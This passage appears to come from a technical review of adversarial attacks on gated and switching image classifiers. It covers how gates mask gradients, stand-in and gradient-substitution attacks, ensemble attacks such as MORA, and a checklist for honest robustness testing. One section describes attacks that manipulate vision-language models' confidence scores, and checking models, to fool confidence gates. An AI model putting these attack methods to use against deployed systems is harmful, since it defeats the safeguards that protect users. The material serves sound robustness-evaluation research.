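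Confidence is always low at the boundary because two classes are tied there, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' examples, the network gives cat 0.977 on the original photograph and bird 0.966 on the starting image, but near the boundary it gives the two classes only 0.440 and 0.441. The defence is therefore active where the attacker needs reliable labels, while most clean images have high enough confidence not to trigger it.

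Zimmer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a standard network that gets 95% of clean images right. These are the results with random noise of a fixed strength against PopSkipJump, an attack designed for classifiers with random outputs:

| Confidence below which the defence is on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
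| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| Always on | 82% | 71% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system regains 12 points of clean accuracy over leaving the defence on, but loses 12 points under attack. The gain is larger when comparing the best settings at a given clean accuracy. Across noise levels and thresholds, accuracy against PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 improved by up to 9 points, with at most a 1-point loss of clean accuracy. Against SurFree, an attack based on the geometry of the decision boundary, the gain with JPEG compression was up to 34 points.

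Zimmer and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on only 100 images per setting, all of which the undefended network had classified correctly. With so few images, a 9-point gain could be due to chance, and picking the best of many settings makes a chance gain more likely.

Some of the results also vary too much for sampling error to explain. With light JPEG compression on CIFAR-100, accuracy under SurFree was 51% at a threshold of 0.8, 94% at 0.9, 49% at 0.99 and 85% with the defence always on. The attack probably failed in some cases for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

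On ImageNet, PopSkipJump left the undefended network with 97% accuracy, so there was almost nothing for the defence to improve.

Adversarial training protected much better than gating against PopSkipJump, the stronger attack. At about 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network kept 83% accuracy under PopSkipJump, compared with 43% for a gated system that used random cropping and resizing. A gated system that used random noise kept up to 62%, at 94% clean accuracy. Against SurFree, a gated system with JPEG compression kept 84%, compared with 76% for the adversarially trained network. The main advantage of gating is that an engineer can add it to an existing network without retraining.

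The method depends on the attacker having to search near the defended network's decision boundary. A white-box attacker can follow gradients to a wrong answer with high confidence, where the defence is off. A transfer attacker can search on another network and submit only the finished image. An attacker who sees confidences can tell when the defence is likely to be active, which is why Zimmer and colleagues consider the method best suited to defending against attackers who see only labels.

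The same reasoning suggests using h as the defence, by taking g's prediction when its confidence is high and h's prediction otherwise. This might work against attackers who see only labels, but these experiments do not test it. It would fail against a white-box attacker for the reason already given.

### Changing the confidence without changing the answer

An attacker can manipulate a gate without changing the answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about images. Each change to an image had to stay within 8/255 and leave every character of the model's answer the same. Within those limits, the attack lowered the model's confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones.

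The seven confidence measures tested included the probability of the answer's words and small networks that estimate correctness from the model's internal activity. On clean images, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 for each of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Under attack, it was 0.09 or lower in all 12, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones.

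That attacker knew which answers were right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know, and who lowered high confidences and raised low ones. They could test this attack fairly on only two of the seven measures, but the AUROC for both fell below 0.5 in every combination.

A gate that uses such confidences can be worse than no gate. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a gate to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected. After they adjusted for each model's normal error rate, an attack aimed at the gate made the accepted answers less accurate than the model's answers as a whole in all 12 combinations.

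An attacker could lower h's confidence in a switching classifier in the same way, without changing h's label. That is half of what it takes to make the classifier output g's wrong answer. However, the models in these tests were not trained to resist attacks. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried adversarial training only on the small networks that estimate an unchanged model's confidence. With one model and question set, the most robust version raised the AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385, still worse than chance, and lowered it on clean images from 0.865 to 0.629. Adversarial training of h changes the whole network, and h's measured margins suggest that its confidence is much harder to shift.

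The confidence could instead come from a separate model that checks the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the image, the question and the answer to a second, independently trained model and used its judgement as the confidence. They then gave the attacker increasing access to that model. The table shows the average AUROC over 12 pairs of models.

| Attacker's access to the checking model | AUROC |
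|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, attack built on the answering model | 0.571 |
| Can see its decisions | 0.601 |
| Can see its scores | 0.480 |
| Full access, including gradients | 0.287 |

The checking model helps only while the attacker has no access to it. It was a fairly weak check even on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.655. On images built against the answering model alone, its AUROC was 0.571, compared with about 0.05 for the answering model's internal confidence. The checking model's AUROC fell below chance once the attacker could see its scores, and fell much further once the attacker had full access.

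Even in the full-access test, each change had to move the checking model's score while keeping the answering model's output identical. Having to meet both conditions with one change did not prevent the attack, though keeping one output fixed is probably easier than moving both.

The judgements that attackers failed to flip were mostly ones the checking model was initially very sure about. For the strongest pair, when the attacker saw only decisions, the initial scores of the judgements that held were on average 0.335 from the decision threshold, compared with 0.047 for those that flipped.

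## Testing a switching classifier without overstating its robustness

An attack may fail because the system is robust or because the attack was unsuited to it. The second explanation is a particular risk with switching classifiers, because most attacks follow gradients, which a gate can easily hide.

### How a switch hides its gradients

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three kinds of defence that mask gradients. Some contain a step with no usable gradient, some add randomness, and some make the gradient vanish or explode. A plain switch has a step with no usable gradient, and reshaping the scores as MixedNUTS does can also make the gradient nearly vanish.

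Suppose a gate outputs h's label for a photograph of a cat. A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes which network the gate selects, so the gradient contains no information about the gate. It also contains none about g, because the system is not using g's answer. An attack that follows this gradient can only push h toward a confident wrong answer, even though it might be enough to fool g and lower h's lead slightly, so that the gate switches to g.

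A mixture has a similar problem when g's output is one-hot. With α = 0.8, g adds 0.2 to the score for cat whether its confidence in cat is 51% or 99%. An attacker can push g most of the way towards dog without changing the mixture's scores, until g's prediction flips and the whole 0.2 moves from cat to dog at once. The gradient is zero on both sides of that jump.

Reshaping h's scores flattens them further. With the CIFAR-100 settings, and ignoring the standardising step, the reshaped score of a class with a standardised score of 4 rises by about 11 per unit of standardised score. For a class with a standardised score of 1, the slope is only about −0.002, negative because of the dip in GELU. The gradient therefore shows how to lower the top class but gives almost no information about which wrong class to raise.

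### Attacking a smooth stand-in

To test MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues built a stand-in, a version of the system whose output changes smoothly. It gives class i the score

(1 − a) · g_i(x) + a · [0.9 · h_i(x) + 0.1 · h′_i(x)],

where g_i is g's ordinary probability, h_i is h's probability before reshaping, and h′_i is its probability afterwards. The gradient mostly bypasses the reshaping but still reflects it slightly. Bai and colleagues chose the weight a with their usual search, run without reshaping, presumably because the real system's α only suits reshaped probabilities.

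One of the stand-in's two uses is the transfer attack, in which the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack follow the stand-in's gradient and the tester checks whether the altered image fools the real system. Square Attack needs no gradient, so it stays the same.

The other method, gradient substitution, keeps the real system's output and replaces only its gradient. The system outputs

stand-in(x) + fixed[real(x) − stand-in(x)],

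where "fixed" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The stand-in's values cancel, which leaves the real output, but the gradient comes entirely from the stand-in. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe this as a general technique for defences with a step that has no usable gradient. It works with unmodified attack software, so Bai and colleagues used it for their RobustBench submission.

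The two methods gave similar robust accuracies:

| Dataset | h alone | MixedNUTS, transfer | MixedNUTS, gradient substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 69.71% | 70.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 41.80% | 41.91% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 58.50% | 58.62% |

Transfer was slightly more effective than substitution on all three datasets. Their gradients differ a little because transfer measures the error on the stand-in's output, while substitution measures it on the real output.

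The close agreement is only partly reassuring, because both methods use the same stand-in and would share any flaw in it. Bai and colleagues give a separate accuracy for each method. Each may break some images that the other misses, so the share of images that survive both is probably slightly lower than either figure.

They also tested the mixture on CIFAR-100 without the bypass, leaving the reshaping fully in the gradient's path, and measured a robust accuracy of 42.97% instead of 41.80%. The difference is small, but it changes the conclusion. At 41.80%, adding g lowers robust accuracy by 0.87 points, whereas at 42.97% the mixture looks 0.30 points more robust than h alone. Both tests used g's ordinary probabilities, so the reshaping alone caused the difference. Leaving g one-hot would probably have inflated the measured robust accuracy further.

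Without the bypass, Square Attack broke 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, and with the bypass it broke none. This hinted that something was wrong, but Square found only a small part of the problem. The better attack broke at least 117 images that had survived all the earlier attacks, including Square. Twelve images in 10,000 is also only 0.12 points, below the 0.2-point drop that triggers AutoAttack's warning, so the lack of a warning for adaptive smoothing is weak evidence that its gradients are sound.

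### A good gradient with the wrong aim

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective, even if every gradient is accurate. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had been published with results from adaptive attacks. A 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues was the closest of the 13 to a switching classifier.

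One version of this defence pairs a standard classifier with ten detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Yin and colleagues adversarially trained each detector to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to other images, even under attack. The system takes the standard classifier's label and checks the score from that label's detector. If the score is below a threshold, the system rejects the image instead of switching to another classifier.

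Yin and colleagues tested the defence quite thoroughly. They attacked the detectors separately with standard methods and designed an attack on the whole system. They also showed that an attack that can change an image without limit turns it into a recognisable picture of the detector's class, which is often a sign of a robust network. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to withstand their attacks too.

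The weakness was that the attack on the whole system could target the wrong detector. The attack first made the standard classifier choose a wrong label, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the standard classifier labels a cat as a dog, only the dog detector matters. But if the truck detector has the highest score, the attack uses its limited changes to raise that score instead.

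Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing one wrong class at the start and keeping it throughout:

1. Raise the standard classifier's score for the chosen class until it leads every other class by a small amount.
2. Then raise the score of that class's detector.
3. Repeat for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 steps of PGD each, and keep the best result.

With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The new attack also saved effort by no longer targeting the standard classifier once that classifier gave the intended wrong label, because the defence ignores the classifier's confidence in that label.

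The defence also has a version without a standard classifier, which uses the label of the highest-scoring detector. The original attack on this version raised the highest wrong detector's score but didn't stop the correct detector's score from rising too. The attack could therefore fail even with no limit on changes to the input. The targeted attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

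Doubling the number of steps and trying ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that their figures were close to the true ones. However, this check only shows that an attack has run for long enough, because a badly aimed attack could also stop improving after 100 steps.

A tester could easily make the same mistake with the class-gap rule, by pushing g towards truck while raising dog in h.

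### Attacks designed for ensembles

A switching classifier is a small ensemble, and researchers have developed attacks for ensembles in general. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) showed that AutoAttack can greatly overstate the robustness of ensembles. It studied defences that train several networks to have different gradients, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others. When an attack averages these gradients, they partly cancel out, so the attack can miss a change that would fool the ensemble.

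MORA gives each network its own weight in the attack. The weight depends on how much the ensemble's lead for the correct class would shrink if that network's lead shrank. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the weight is proportional to

s_k · (1 + s_y − s_k),

where s_y is the network's probability for the correct class and s_k is its probability for the strongest wrong class. A network with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 gets a weight of 0.02, while one with 0.55 and 0.35 gets 0.42. The attack therefore concentrates on networks that are close to changing their answer. Once a network is wrong, its weight drops to zero.

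The effect depends strongly on how the ensemble combines its answers. These are the robust accuracies for eight networks trained with a method called GAL, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6/255:

| How the ensemble combines answers | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| Majority vote | 31.39% | 20.16% |
| Average of logits | 30.89% | 30.66% |

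AutoAttack did almost as well as MORA when the ensemble averaged logits, but it overstated robustness by 10 or 11 points for the other two ways of combining outputs. This is worrying for MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, which both average probabilities rather than logits. MORA also needed fewer steps, at most 1,400 per image compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack.

However, the GAL networks had no adversarial training. For ensembles of adversarially trained networks with a limit of 0.03, AutoAttack and MORA differed by at most 0.1 points when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and by 1.3 to 1.7 points when it took a vote. A mixture of g and h falls between these cases because it has one network of each kind, and a one-hot g works much like a vote.

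Yu and colleagues did not test pairs of standard and robust networks, and MORA would need some changes to attack such a pair well. It assumes that every network has equal weight, but h has most of the weight in a mixture. It also stops attacking g as soon as g is wrong, even if h gives almost no probability to the class g predicts. MORA's targeted version would help with this second problem because it aims the attack at one chosen class.

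*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) presents another ensemble attack, which tries to fool every network at once. This is useful for adversarial training, but it is harder than defeating a switch, which can choose g's wrong label even when h is correct. If this attack failed on a switching classifier, that would be only weak evidence of the classifier's robustness.

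Even one network can have the problems of an ensemble if it combines several internal predictions. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from different layers, using noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. As with Yin and colleagues' detectors, attacks on it produced patterns that resembled the target class. Such patterns show that the gradients contain some information, but they are a poor measure of robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking and used standard adaptive techniques to reduce the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

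### Independent tests of MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing

As of December 2026, there seem to be no published attacks designed specifically for MixedNUTS or adaptive smoothing, and no independent attacks on either system from 2025 or 2026. The best outside evidence comes from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which attacked 29 models from RobustBench, including adaptive smoothing for CIFAR-10 and MixedNUTS for ImageNet. Its main attack, PMA, directly increases the gap between the highest probability given to a wrong class and the probability given to the correct class. The paper used the same attacks on every model and did not adapt them to the gates.

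Adaptive smoothing kept 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack and 67.07% under a combination of PMA and 16 other attacks. The difference of 0.99 points is small, but for the other nine CIFAR-10 models it was only 0.07 to 0.18 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to miss more weaknesses in the gated system than in single networks, and an attack designed around the gate might find others.

The results for MixedNUTS are more encouraging. Its accuracy was 58.31% under AutoAttack and 58.22% under PMA combined with a targeted version of APGD. This 0.09-point difference is within the range for the other ten ImageNet models. But Xie and colleagues did not try all 17 attacks on MixedNUTS, and they did not test its CIFAR versions.

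In the same experiments, a weaker attack overstated the robustness of MixedNUTS. PGD with cross-entropy left 67.55% accuracy, 9.2 points more than AutoAttack did. For the other ten ImageNet models, the difference was only 2.0 to 3.6 points. One likely reason is that cross-entropy increases with any drop in the correct class's probability, whereas a successful attack on the mixture has to raise the same wrong class in both networks.

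This can even change how models rank. Xie and colleagues also tested five ImageNet models on photographs from the web, counting how often each model kept its original label under attack. Under PGD with cross-entropy, MixedNUTS scored 29.46% and no other model exceeded 22.76%, so MixedNUTS looked the most robust. Under AutoAttack, it scored 16.64% and came third.

### What a convincing test should include

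A claim that a switching classifier is robust should pass at least these tests:

1. **The attack covers the whole system.** Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that mixes each image with others before classifying it. Its developers' adaptive attack had left about 57% accuracy. An attack that included the mixing step reduced this to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the network without the defence.
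2. **The tester replaces hard or flat steps with smooth ones.** Otherwise the result may be too high, as it was for MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100. The tester must still count successes on the real system.
3. **At least one attack uses no gradients.** For an ensemble of four encrypted vision transformers, *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) reports at least 98.18% accuracy under three gradient-based attacks but 1.54% under Square Attack. Choosing three or four of the networks at random raised the figure under Square to 76.50%. That may partly reflect a weaker test, since Square compares the system's outputs and randomness makes those comparisons unreliable.
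4. **The tester compares the system with h alone.** If the system looks more robust than h, the attack may be at fault. On RobustBench, for example, MeanSparse's apparent gain over the CIFAR-100 network it modifies disappeared under gradient substitution.
5. **The attack tries each wrong class in turn and pushes both networks towards it.** This change alone exposed most of the weakness in Yin and colleagues' defence.
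6. **The tester varies the error measure and how much the attack targets each network.** Cross-entropy worked poorly on MixedNUTS, and equal weighting worked poorly on the GAL ensembles.
7. **An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.** For adaptive smoothing, combining 17 attacks broke 99 more images than AutoAttack alone.
8. **The tester checks that every altered image stays within ε.** An early version of the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large, and Zhang and colleagues had to correct their results. A mistake like this makes a system look less robust than it is.
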